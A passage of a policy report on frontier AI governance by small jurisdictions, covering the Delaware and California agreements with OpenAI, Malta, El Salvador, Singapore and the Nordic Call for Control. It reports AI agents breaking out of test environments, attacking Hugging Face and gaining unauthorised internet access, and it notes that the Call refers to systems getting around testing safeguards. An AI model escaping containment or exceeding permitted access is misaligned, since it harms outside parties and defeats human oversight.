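Delaware acted alongside California, so it is hard to say how much Delaware would have obtained by itself. California, with about 39 million people, supervises charities that hold assets there even if they are incorporated elsewhere. OpenAI also has its headquarters, thousands of employees and a large share of its business in California.

California's memorandum contains nearly all of the same safety terms and more ways to check compliance. The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change in the company's mission, or a move of either headquarters out of California. Senior company officials must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter. The office can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to review the transactions that require notice, and disputes go to a court in San Francisco.

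The memorandum still defines the directors' duties by reference to Delaware law, and American courts generally apply the law of the state of incorporation to a corporation's internal affairs. Before the settlement, it was uncertain how far that principle applied to OpenAI. In a letter to Bonta in May 2025, OpenAI (2025) noted that a petition against its plans had raised questions about the scope of his authority and about whether Delaware or California law applied. Because the two attorneys general negotiated together, OpenAI could gain little by invoking one state's law against the other's.

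### What critics said was missing

Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* had urged both officials to reject an earlier version of the plan. After the agreement, the group's co-president, Robert Weissman, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because no one had seen it impose its values on the for-profit business. CalMatters (2025) asked OpenAI what would keep the nonprofit independent and got no answer.

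The main weakness was that almost the same people sat on both boards. The nonprofit also received about 26% of the company, worth some $130 billion at the time, so delaying a profitable model could cost it a lot of money. The directors' duty to ignore financial interests on safety questions is meant to deal with this. But an outsider can seldom tell why a director voted for a release, and the agreements don't define which decisions count as "safety and security".

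In a review of compliance, Not For Private Gain (2026) found no public evidence that the nonprofit had anyone dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people to make grants. The safety committee consists of part-time board members, and the contract that gives it a right to approve the company's actions is not public.

### Whether anyone has used the conditions

Kolter testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and that its requests for more information had held up other releases. His testimony is the best evidence that the committee's power matters, but as Not For Private Gain quotes it, it doesn't show when or why the committee acted. The committee had the same authority before the restructuring, so it might have asked for both delays without any agreement with Delaware.

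The committee faced a harder test that summer, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required", according to Not For Private Gain. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, three days after agents crashed an internal server. The committee's remit covers such decisions, but it isn't publicly known whether anyone told it about the earlier problems. OpenAI has since said the committee is overseeing its investigation.

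In August OpenAI paused some training and testing because its next model, Astra, was approaching a critical level of cyber capability. Not For Private Gain credits the pause to the Preparedness Framework, the company's safety policy. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes another pause, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Neither pause is known to have come from the committee or from an attorney general invoking the conditions. The agreements could still have had an indirect effect, because managers who know a committee can stop a release may act before it does.

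OpenAI met one specific condition on time. On 9 September the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board without joining the company's. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of the agreement's first year, notes that he is one of only two such directors out of 11. It suggests that OpenAI may have wanted good publicity during the uproar over the attack, but the deadline would have required OpenAI to appoint someone by late October anyway.

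Enforcement has so far relied mainly on other powers. California Attorney General Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on 30 September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026), and sued the company and its nonprofit on 16 November. *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) accuses OpenAI of knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents but disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The suit seeks court orders and penalties of $2,500 per violation under unfair competition and public nuisance laws that apply to any business in California. OpenAI's spokesperson replied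 that the suit singles the company out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified (quoted in Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

*Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported on 2 November that Delaware had, more quietly, served its own subpoena. A state doesn't have to be a company's legal seat to issue a subpoena, and the Alabama Attorney General's Office issued one as well. Delaware's distinctive power would be to ask a court to enforce the duties of the nonprofit's directors. Jennings said when she announced the agreement that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom", but there is no public sign that it has gone to court against OpenAI.

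### The threat to reincorporate and the host's dependence

Delaware has reason to be careful because companies can move their incorporation elsewhere. In January 2024, a Delaware judge cancelled Elon Musk's pay package at Tesla, worth about $56 billion. Musk moved SpaceX's incorporation to Texas within weeks, and Tesla's shareholders approved the same move that June. In March 2025, soon after reports that Meta was considering leaving, Delaware's legislature made it harder for shareholders to challenge deals that benefit a controlling owner. Corporate fees and taxes provide more than a quarter of the state's general revenue, so if many companies left, the state would have less money for schools and hospitals, and its lawyers would lose business.

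Delaware's politicians treated the OpenAI agreement partly as good news for this business. The Delaware Governor's Office celebrated the state as OpenAI's "corporate home" in *Governor Meyer Issues Statement on Delaware Department of Justice Settlement with OpenAI* (2025). Senator Chris Coons's office said in *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI* (2025) that the agreement reinforced the state's position in corporate governance. Companies can also try to influence who becomes attorney general. Baker (2026), in *AI money floods into Delaware's race for AG*, described a burst of advertising by a new group linked to the AI industry before the 2026 Democratic primary for the office. Delaware has only a million people, so a national industry can afford to outspend everyone else in a race there.

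OpenAI would find it harder to leave Delaware than Tesla did. Delaware's attorney general would have advance notice and could go to court if a move weakened the nonprofit's rights. California's authority would continue wherever OpenAI was incorporated. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2025 that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California if the restructuring ran into trouble, although the company denied planning to leave. The headquarters clause in the memorandum suggests that Bonta took the possibility seriously. But the clause requires only notice, and OpenAI's directors can still move the company if they decide that the mission requires it.

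To change its lead authority under the GDPR, a company has to move the people who decide how it uses data, not just file papers. This makes Ireland harder to leave than Delaware. Ireland is dependent in a different way, because ten companies, mostly American multinationals, pay more than half of its corporation tax. There is no proof that this influenced the data protection regulator, which is legally independent and has fined several of the country's largest employers. Provoking all ten companies at once would still put much of the government's corporation tax revenue at risk.

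Few small jurisdictions could copy Delaware, which took a century to become the legal home of about two thirds of the 500 largest American companies. Even Delaware's power over OpenAI depended on the fact that a charity happened to control the company. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation too, but no charity controls it, so the attorney general doesn't represent its beneficiaries in the same way. Google's parent company, Alphabet, is an ordinary Delaware corporation. Jennings also had unusually good timing, because OpenAI needed her office's consent to a transaction that its investors wanted. A small jurisdiction where no large AI developers are incorporated might try to attract organisations that evaluate models instead.

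## AI laws and certification in small jurisdictions

Unlike Delaware, most small jurisdictions are not the legal seat of a frontier developer, so they have to decide what to legislate, if anything, about AI systems built elsewhere. Malta offered certificates, El Salvador offered developers legal protection, and the Isle of Man passed a law about data. The value of such measures for frontier safety depends on whether they cover model developers, require them to test anything, have an enforcer, and have changed any developer's behavior. These measures have achieved little by those standards, and there is no good evidence that any of them changed how a frontier developer tests or releases its models.

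### How Malta's AI certificate worked

On 3 October 2019 Silvio Schembri, Malta's junior minister for the digital economy, launched the country's national AI strategy at a technology conference. He wanted the "Blockchain Island" to become the "Ultimate AI Launchpad", where companies would develop and test AI before selling it abroad. He also launched what the Government of Malta's *Launch of Malta’s National AI Strategy and the first-world AI Certification programme* (2019) describes as the world's first national programme for certifying AI. The programme was then a set of draft rules, open for comment until 1 November. *AI Certification* (2021), an academic assessment of such schemes, dates the programme's start to the summer of 2020.

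The Malta Digital Innovation Authority, set up in 2018 to certify blockchain technology, ran the voluntary programme. Its *AI Innovative Technology Arrangement Guidelines* (2019) defined AI broadly enough to include neural networks and language processing, along with older techniques such as expert systems. A language model could therefore have qualified. But each certificate covered a system with declared purposes, which suits a tool for reading X-rays better than a general-purpose model with thousands of uses.

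An application went through four steps:

1. The applicant sent the authority a "blueprint" describing the system's purposes, training data, algorithms, accuracy, limitations and behaviour when something went wrong. It also supplied information about its owners and managers.
2. If the authority approved of the plan and the people, it issued a letter of intent.
3. The applicant hired a systems auditor, a firm registered with the authority, to check the system against the blueprint and the authority's standards.
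4. The authority reviewed the auditor's report and, if satisfied, issued a certificate valid for two years.

A company could apply before its system went live, in which case an auditor examined the system before certification, again about six months after launch, and then every year. This was a kind of pre-deployment audit, several years before governments began asking frontier developers for one.

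Some of the other requirements resemble later proposals for frontier AI. Every certified system needed a named technical administrator who could intervene if it caused users a material loss or seriously broke the law. If the administrator failed to act without a good reason, Malta's authority could step in. The authority could waive this requirement if the technology made intervention difficult, as long as the developer told users. The shutdown requirement in California's vetoed S.B. 1047 was a stronger version of Malta's rule. Most systems also needed a "forensic node", a log of the system's activity kept physically in Malta. After an accident, investigators could have obtained the log without asking a foreign court.

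However, the auditor worked largely from the applicant's description. If a developer didn't mention that its model could help someone make a biological weapon, the auditor had no instruction in the guidelines to look for that risk. The authority's ethical criteria covered fairness, bias, explainability, social inclusion and coercion. That focus is understandable for 2019, when GPT-2 was the best-known language model and few legislators were thinking about catastrophic misuse.

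*AI Certification* rated Malta's scheme highly feasible because the country had a dedicated regulator that could judge both the applications and the auditors. It also approved of certifying a system for a specific use and naming a person responsible for it. *A Pragmatic Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Ellul, McCarthy and colleagues, 2021) presented Malta's framework as a way to protect users by examining the underlying technology. This account is well informed but not independent, since Ellul chaired the regulator and McCarthy was its first chief executive.

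### Whether anyone wanted the certificate

Malta probably certified few AI systems under the programme, and perhaps none. Kenneth Brincat, who became the authority's chief executive in October 2021, said in an interview with Camilleri Clarke, *Malta at the forefront of technology certification*, that more and more businesses were asking for certification. He gave no figures to support this, and the authority's later publications are evidence against it.

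In its *Annual Report 2022*, the Malta Digital Innovation Authority said it was designing a new framework to extend certification beyond distributed ledgers, the technology behind blockchain. This suggests that it had not certified AI systems in the previous two years. The section on the year's recognitions in its *2025 Annual Report & Financial Statements* lists nine applications from technical experts and ten active applications to a testing programme, but no certified AI systems. The OECD's *AI Certification Programme* (2025), an entry in its database of AI policies, lists Malta's scheme as inactive and complete, but it also classifies the scheme as a university education programme, so the entry is not very reliable.

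The number of auditors also fell. The Malta Digital Innovation Authority had registered at least five firms, according to its *MDIA certifies its fifth Systems Auditor*, but by mid-2026 its public list, *System Auditors*, named only RNG Labs International. Much of the auditors' work had probably come from crypto firms. BDO Malta, one of the first auditors registered, explained that these firms needed an audit to get a licence. That requirement ended when MiCA replaced Malta's 2018 law.

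AI companies had little reason to apply for certification, which no law required. An applicant had to pay two fees, hire an auditor and appoint a technical administrator, and a foreign applicant also needed a resident agent. Mondaq's *MDIA launches consultation on technology driven ITA sandbox* reports that the authority recognised the high barrier to entry and proposed a sandbox, in which small firms could develop a product under its guidance, to make audits affordable for them.

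Malta's crypto licence had much the same problem before MiCA. For a frontier developer, certification would have been a worse deal, because the developer would also have had to describe its training data and algorithms to a foreign government. The authority had no way to press developers to apply. Brincat said the authority could not issue fines because certification was voluntary.

The 2019 programme was therefore almost entirely irrelevant. It resembles the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021, but as with MiCA, a common source explains the resemblance better than copying does. Schembri suggested that the programme may have influenced the Act when he wrote in the authority's 2022 report that the coming Act contained requirements Malta had already undertaken. But the Maltese government had said in 2019 that its ethical framework drew on the work of international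 bodies, and the Act's checks on high-risk systems follow the EU's long-established law on product safety.

### What replaced it

Malta now uses *The Technology Assessment Recognition Framework (TARF)*, which covers many technologies and has four levels. A firm can assess itself at level 0 and receive an acknowledgement. Completing the sandbox (level 1) or a technology review (level 2) earns a "mark of credit", and only level 3 leads to a certificate. Applicants need some real connection to Malta and choose which controls the authority assesses. The official timetable allows 20 days for the assessment.

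The lower levels address the complaint about cost, but they offer outsiders much less assurance. In April 2026, for example, the Malta Digital Innovation Authority gave a mark of credit to an AI utilities pilot project run by the country's environment and energy ministry. The authority's *Mark of Credit* (2026) states that the assessment covered data privacy and security, change management, organisational structure and alignment with the national ethical framework. It also states that the mark, which lasts a year, is not a licence or a regulatory approval.

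The authority was assessing another public body's project, which appears to be one of six that the authority had helped to fund and manage under the 2019 strategy. That may do no harm in a utilities pilot, but a government that wanted foreign customers to trust its assessments of frontier models would need assessors who are more independent of what they assess.

The authority finally gained compulsory powers through EU law. In 2025 Malta made it the lead national authority for the AI Act, responsible for AI systems in every field except law enforcement, with the power to impose penalties. The authority says that Malta was the first member state to publish legislation fully implementing the Act. Denmark, another small state, had passed its own implementing law that May, so the claim is true only if Denmark's law did not implement the Act fully. The Commission enforces the Act's duties on frontier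 developers, so the authority's powers don't cover them. Malta's say in those duties is mostly limited to its seat on the EU's AI Board, where all member states are represented.

### El Salvador's protection for registered developers

Malta asked AI companies to accept extra scrutiny in exchange for a certificate. El Salvador asked them for much less and offered something that they might value more. Its law to promote AI, published on 3 March 2025, created a National Agency for Artificial Intelligence and a national register of developers and operators. Benítez Nassar, in *El Salvador will promote Artificial Intelligence with a new law*, describes the benefits of registering under the text as first published, before a later amendment:

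- Developers are not liable when other people misuse their tools, or when people use the tools outside El Salvador.
- The law protects experimental research.
- Courts cannot apply measures that limit the use of open-domain data.

If a criminal used a registered company's model to write software that empties people's bank accounts, then under the exemption a Salvadoran victim could still sue the criminal but probably not the company. A victim in Spain could sue the company there, because a Spanish judge would have no obligation to apply El Salvador's exemption, even though its text covers use abroad. The protection is therefore most useful to companies with many users or assets in El Salvador.

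The exemption gives developers less reason to test whether their models make misuse easier, because they are less likely to have to pay for that misuse. The legislature could have kept some of this incentive by protecting only developers who tested their models for dangerous capabilities and published the results, but it tied the protection to registration instead. Developers must also use AI ethically and responsibly and tell users about commercial uses of the technology, but these duties are far too general for judging whether a frontier model is safe to release.

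The law does contain some provisions on risk. The agency had 90 days to set regulatory criteria and design a way to assess systems that handle confidential or personal data. AI connected with public institutions, or with activities that administrative authorities supervise, must also meet the standards of the State Cybersecurity Agency. These provisions mainly cover data and public-sector security, so a private developer could comply with all of them and still release a model capable of helping with a serious cyberattack.

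El Salvador has an agency to enforce its AI law, but the agency is not independent. It is attached to the presidency, and the president appoints its director. The government passed the law to attract developers, so it is unlikely to let the agency drive them away.

There is little sign that frontier developers have moved to El Salvador. Google opened an office in San Salvador in 2024, before the law existed. In December 2025 the American developer xAI agreed to bring its Grok chatbot to more than a million students in Salvadoran public schools. The deal made El Salvador a customer of xAI, which probably gave the government more influence over a frontier developer than the register did, because a state buying a product for a million children can refuse to sign until it has seen the safety tests.

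El Salvador's law is a clear attempt to create a regulatory haven, but the country is not one yet because it has not had an influx of foreign firms.

### Offshore financial centres and the Vatican

In 2026 the Isle of Man passed a law on data asset foundations, which covers data that AI developers need but does not regulate the developers. A foundation is a legal body with no owners that holds property for a stated purpose. The new kind lets an organisation set rules about who may use its data and how, and place the data in the foundation under those rules. A hospital group, for example, might use one to license medical images to companies training AI while keeping control over further uses. The law may encourage better records of where training data comes from, but it does not require anyone to test a model.

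The Manx government has also said it has no AI-specific law and will not adopt the EU's AI Act. In 2018, by contrast, the Isle of Man and Jersey both passed data protection laws modelled closely on the GDPR, and the European Commission confirmed in January 2024 that personal data could continue to flow to them freely. Copying the AI Act would bring no comparable benefit. A Manx company selling AI in the EU has to follow the Act whatever the island does, and a local copy would only add costs for a company that sells nothing there. These choices fit fairly well with ITIF's view that governments adopt European rules to keep market access.

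Jersey, the Cayman Islands and Bermuda have likewise relied mostly on data protection law and financial supervision. In 2025 the Bermuda Monetary Authority, which supervises the territory's large insurance industry, published a discussion paper on AI in financial services. It proposed holding boards responsible for the AI their companies use, with stricter expectations where the risks are greater. This role suits a regulator that already knows the insurers it supervises. The proposal could affect frontier developers indirectly if insurers demanded evidence of testing before buying a model, but insurers would mostly ask about errors in their own business.

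The Vatican has set AI rules for its own institutions. A decree in force since January 2025 prohibits certain uses of AI within Vatican City, such as manipulating people subliminally or discriminating against them. It also reserves the interpretation of law to human judges and creates a five-member commission to monitor how the city state uses AI. These rules bind users, not developers. The Vatican has fewer than a thousand residents, but it can enforce the rules fully because it controls the offices that must follow them.

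| Measure | Covers frontier developers? | Requires safety tests? | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malta's 2019 certificate | Only if they applied | An audit, but not for dangerous capabilities | Innovation authority, without fines |
| Malta's role under the AI Act | No, the Commission does | For some high-risk uses of AI | Innovation authority, with penalties |
| El Salvador's 2025 law | If they register | Not for dangerous capabilities | Agency under the president |
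| Isle of Man's 2026 law | No | No | Not applicable to model safety |
| Jersey, Cayman Islands and Bermuda | Only through general laws | No | Privacy and financial regulators |
| Vatican decree | No | No | Five-member commission |

### Staff and expertise

Even a well-designed law would need people who can tell whether a developer's tests are any good. Malta's innovation authority had 21 employees in 2022 and 44 in 2025, of whom only about 16 (36%) worked in technical or specialised roles. The UK's AI Security Institute, which studies frontier models full-time, has more than a hundred technical staff.

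Those 44 people also have many other duties. In 2025 the authority was responsible for the AI Act, cybersecurity certification, data sharing and Malta's digital identity wallet, and it delivered robotics sessions at 30 summer-school centres. By its own count, it also gave more than 700 opinions on policy documents and legal texts that year. A small member state has to deal with every EU law on technology, just as a large one does, so it has much more work relative to its population.

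Hiring is difficult too. Brincat said that Malta had a shortage of blockchain and AI skills, which would last until students had graduated and gained experience. The authority bought in legal and technical expertise when it could not recruit, according to its 2022 report. It spent €454,090 on these services that year, about half the €880,918 it spent on staff. It spent another €428,435 on information services, mostly promotion, advertising, publications and conferences. To train more specialists locally, it awarded 23 postgraduate scholarships in 2025, worth up to €20,000 for a doctorate, but a frontier developer can easily outbid a small government for the graduates.

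Consultants can fill some gaps, but many of the people who know how to evaluate a frontier model work for the developers or depend on them for access. A small regulator that can't judge their work may end up trusting whichever expert the developer recommends.

ESMA's review of Malta's crypto licensing showed that a lack of staff isn't the only possible problem. The innovation authority's official tasks include promoting new technology and protecting Malta's reputation as well as certifying products, according to Business Now. It may therefore hesitate to announce that a well-known company has failed an assessment.

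Procurement, which the UNDP's study singled out as important, requires less expertise than regulation. A ministry that cannot run tests itself can ask for an outside evaluator's report and a promise to disclose incidents. It still needs someone who can read the report and notice what the evaluator did not examine, but one or two such people could serve a whole government.

### Acting quickly and learning

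In their defense, small administrations can act quickly and correct their mistakes. In a small government the minister, the regulator and the main companies often know one another, and a new rule passes through fewer departments. Malta announced its AI certificate a year and a half before the Commission proposed the AI Act. When few firms wanted full certification, the authority created a sandbox. In 2022 it added technical experts to guide the participants, and it then made the sandbox the second of the new framework's four levels.

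Brincat said that neighbouring EU countries had asked the authority to share what it knew about putting such rules into practice. According to the authority's 2025 report, several member states requested presentations on its sandbox, and it contributed to a group drafting EU rules on AI sandboxes. This is the best evidence that Malta's AI policy has influenced anyone abroad, but it comes from the authority itself, and the presentations may not have changed the final rules. Sandboxes also help small firms comply with the law, which is a very different task from deciding whether a frontier model is too dangerous to release.

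Malta announced policies faster than it built the programs to carry them out. The authority was already planning a broader framework in 2022, and by 2025 only two projects joined the sandbox and three completed it. A regulator that handles so few cases will learn slowly, even if it is willing to change course. El Salvador's 90-day deadlines raise a different doubt, since an agency that has to write its rules that quickly has little time to hear from critics or find out what developers do.

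Speed is most useful when a small government can borrow the knowledge it lacks. For example, it could adopt a larger jurisdiction's reporting form within weeks and ask developers to send it the same documents. But officials will not learn how to evaluate a frontier model from domestic experience with utilities pilots or insurance software. They need access to the models and to people who already test them. Singapore has sought this access by joining other countries' institutes in shared testing exercises.

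## Small states in international agreements on frontier AI

Singapore has about six million people and no binding law on frontier models. It has tried to influence how others handle them by hosting meetings, testing models with other governments and publishing voluntary guidance. RSIS's *The Strategic Use of Artificial Intelligence by Small States* (2025), a commentary from a Singaporean university, argues that small states are gaining ground as "honest brokers" in AI governance. Norway and Finland have used an older diplomatic method, writing a short text and asking other leaders to sign it.

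### Singapore's research consensus and joint tests

In April 2025 more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. They included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and from Tsinghua University in Beijing. The resulting document, the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, divides the field into three areas:

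- **Development** is about building systems that behave as intended, which includes specifying that behaviour precisely and checking that the system follows it.
- **Assessment** is about measuring what a system can do and how much harm it could cause.
- **Control** is about monitoring systems in use and intervening when they go wrong, even if a system resists.

The document argues that competitors can share some of this work because they all benefit from it. For example, if a Chinese laboratory found a better way to detect that a model was deceiving its testers, an American laboratory could use the method without either losing a commercial advantage.

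The participants acted as experts, so the consensus doesn't bind any company or government, and it doesn't specify which test result should stop a release. Many of its ideas came from the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chaired and about 30 governments backed. Singapore's main contribution was to bring Americans and Chinese together, two months after the United States had refused to sign the declaration of a global AI summit in Paris. According to RSIS, Singapore hosts large technology firms from both countries and avoids taking sides, which probably made it an acceptable place to meet.

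Singapore has also gained practical experience through a network of government AI safety institutes that was founded in November 2024 with ten members. In one joint exercise, Singapore and Japan led tests of two models in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The testers found that the models' safeguards were often somewhat weaker in other languages than in English, and that people had to check the grades that AI systems gave the answers. In a later exercise on AI agents, Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, while Britain led the work on cybersecurity.

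These exercises are useful to a small state because the members share the cost and learn from one another's mistakes. But the models in the language tests were already on the market, so Singapore learned how to test models without gaining any power to delay a model's release. Tran's idea that a country like Singapore could verify American and Chinese claims about their models would require much more access than these tests did.

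### Voluntary guidance from Singapore

In January 2026 Singapore published a governance framework for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. It advises organisations to limit an agent's access to tools and data, make particular people accountable for it, apply technical controls and teach users what it can't do. Such advice was relevant to incidents that summer in which agents got out of test environments. However, the framework is voluntary and mainly addresses organisations that deploy agents. There is no sign that it changed how OpenAI or Anthropic ran their tests.

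Singapore's earlier guidance did influence other governments. Its general AI governance framework, first published in 2019, organised its advice under four headings: internal governance, the level of human involvement, operations management, and communication with stakeholders. In 2024 the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), whose members have nearly 700 million people, published an AI guide with essentially the same four headings. Singapore chaired the meeting of digital ministers that released it. Because the choice of headings is arbitrary, such a close match is good evidence of copying, and much better than any evidence that other governments copied Malta on crypto or AI. Singapore therefore set a trend in its region, but for voluntary advice on ordinary business uses of AI.

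Singapore and Rwanda launched the *AI Playbook for Small States* in September 2024. RSIS describes it as a compilation of AI strategies from members of the Forum of Small States. The playbook could save a government with few specialists a good deal of work, but it is mostly about using AI and building the skills and infrastructure to do so, so a country could follow all of its advice without asking anything of a frontier developer.

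### Small states and the Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, adopted the first binding international treaty on AI in May 2024. Thomas Schneider, a Swiss diplomat, chaired the negotiations. Nine states and the EU signed the treaty when it opened for signature that September. Six of the nine have well under ten million people: Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Moldova, Norway and San Marino. The others were Britain, Israel and the United States.

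The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. San Marino's ratification counts as much as Britain's, so Andorra, Iceland, Moldova, Norway and San Marino could bring the treaty into force without any large state. But it would then bind only those five countries, and no frontier developer is based in any of them. The United States signed under President Biden, but it isn't bound to carry out the treaty unless it ratifies it.

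The convention protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law from harmful uses of AI. Its parties must assess and reduce risks and, "where appropriate", require testing before a system's first use. Later statements on frontier AI took a similar approach. But the convention sets no threshold for frontier models and doesn't specify any dangerous capabilities to test for. Governments can also choose to apply its obligations directly to private companies or to address those companies' risks by other means. The United States and several other countries wanted this flexibility.

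The treaty exempts research on systems that aren't yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It might therefore cover a test in which agents break into another company's computers and expose people's data. Its wording arguably fits the summer's incidents better than that of the EU's AI Act, but only a party with power over the developer could make much use of it.

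### The UN's scientific panel and dialogue

Costa Rica, with about five million people, and Spain led the negotiations that created two UN bodies on AI in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who review the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting for governments and others. When the General Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026, 117 states voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

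The UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, co-chaired the first UN dialogue on AI governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide*, it was the first international AI forum in which all 193 UN members sat alongside companies, researchers and civil society. The next session will be in New York in May 2027. The role gives small states some influence because chairs can decide which speakers and subjects get attention, but the dialogue doesn't make binding rules.

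The forum does help with a problem that *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) describes. Governments, companies and international organisations have adopted hundreds of AI guides and principles, but only a few states take part continuously in the most important discussions. Natorski also argues that governments still make the main decisions in forums that include companies. This argument is convincing for the wording of voluntary international commitments, but less so for the conduct of frontier developers, who decide what to build and when to test it.

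### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Norway and Finland began their campaign after American developers warned about their own technology. Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) ("AI warnings have made Støre call abroad") reports that warnings from the leaders of three big American AI companies had led Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, to contact colleagues in other countries. On 16 September 2026 Støre told the news agency NTB that governments would have intervened if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of their products.

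Five days later, Støre and President Alexander Stubb of Finland launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. Its text refers to AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. As published by the President of the Republic of Finland (*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026), it makes three demands:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, "including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation". Qualified evaluators should have enough access to assess the risks.
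2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. Countries in every region should have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI models cross capability thresholds.

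Under the first demand, companies would include mandatory testing in their own protocols, but governments would not clearly have to require it by law. A developer could make testing compulsory for its staff, choose the tests itself and still meet the demand as literally worded. Under the third and most ambitious demand, governments would only have to explore the idea.

Testing and thresholds had both been proposed before. In 2023, governments at a summit in Britain agreed to test models before and after deployment, as Axios reported in *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023). In September 2025, more than 200 politicians, Nobel laureates and experts signed a letter asking for an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026, according to Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025). The Call was less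 demanding than the letter because it did not name any red lines or set a deadline for agreeing on them.

### Who signed the Call

*Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* ("President Stubb and the Prime Minister of Norway"), a 2026 announcement by the President of the Republic of Finland, reports that 22 leaders from 20 countries signed. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, as did Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission.

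| Population | Countries on the first list |
|---|---|
| Under ten million | Bahrain, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, Norway, Singapore |
| Ten million or more | Australia, Canada, Germany, Kazakhstan, Kenya, the Netherlands, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates |

Iceland was the only microstate on the list. Small states made up half of it, roughly their share of the UN's membership, so they showed no unusually strong interest in the subject.

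Later counts differ. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported 21 countries and the Commission on 22 September. Two days later, *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), a response from the campaign group Future of Life Institute, mentioned 22 countries. The Call was open to new signatories, so some leaders might have joined after the launch. But both sources could also have counted each leader as a separate country, since the first list has 22 names, or 21 without von der Leyen. The second explanation is more likely because the Norwegian broadcaster NRK was still reporting 22 leaders on 28 September.

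The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were missing, according to Stanciuc. The first two matter most for any norm that depends on the countries where developers build frontier models. The day after the launch, President Trump told the UN that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Støre accepted that international control would work only if the United States and China took part.

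The Call also met criticism in Norway. Eriksen (2026), in *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop* ("Harsh criticism of Støre's AI appeal"), quotes Malcolm Langford, a law professor at the University of Oslo, who said the Call contained no treaty, obligation or possibility of sanctions. He called it a promise to make rules rather than the rules themselves. Morten Goodwin, a professor of AI at the University of Agder, said that leaders' signatures don't control what an American company develops, although he thought such appeals might help in the long run.

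When NRK asked Norway's digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, what a call would change, he conceded that the question was fair. He answered that Norway had little choice but to use every diplomatic means available while a few companies in a few countries led the research (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026, *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ*, "Støre with an international AI initiative"). This is a reasonable case for trying diplomacy, but it doesn't explain why the governments that signed the text were asked to do so little.

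Aguirre urged every country to license AI companies, make them liable for harm and bar them from its market if they failed to meet basic safety requirements. Norway and Finland could adopt some of these measures at home, although EU law would limit what they could do alone. A commitment to buy only independently tested models would have been easier and would have made the Call more credible.

### What the Paris declaration kept

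Seven weeks after the Call, President Emmanuel Macron hosted about 50 participants, many by video, and announced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Governments signed it, as did companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The declaration mentions the Nordic text by name, along with four earlier processes or meetings.

The table compares the Call's demands with the Paris text in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

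| The Call, 21 September | The Paris declaration, 9 November | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory testing before release | Compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise | Softened |
| Independent evaluators with enough access | Developers support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | Softened |
| Common standards | A common evaluation framework, a standard format for findings and a public repository | Kept, in more detail |
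| Shared reports of serious incidents | Stronger reporting arrangements, with a possible new mechanism to explore | Partly kept |
| Scientific capacity and trusted evaluation for all regions | More accessible evaluation methods and results | Narrowed |
| An international institution and capability thresholds | Neither | Dropped |
| No demand for shutdown mechanisms | Developers commit to shutdown mechanisms, including during training and internal use | Added |
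| No demand for whistleblower protection | Governments commit to confidential channels for whistleblowers | Added |

Developers promise "strict compliance" with safety standards under national authorities' oversight, but this commitment requires nothing of them in a country that has set no standards for frontier models. They also promise to support independent evaluation only in ways "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company could argue that it already does this and change nothing.

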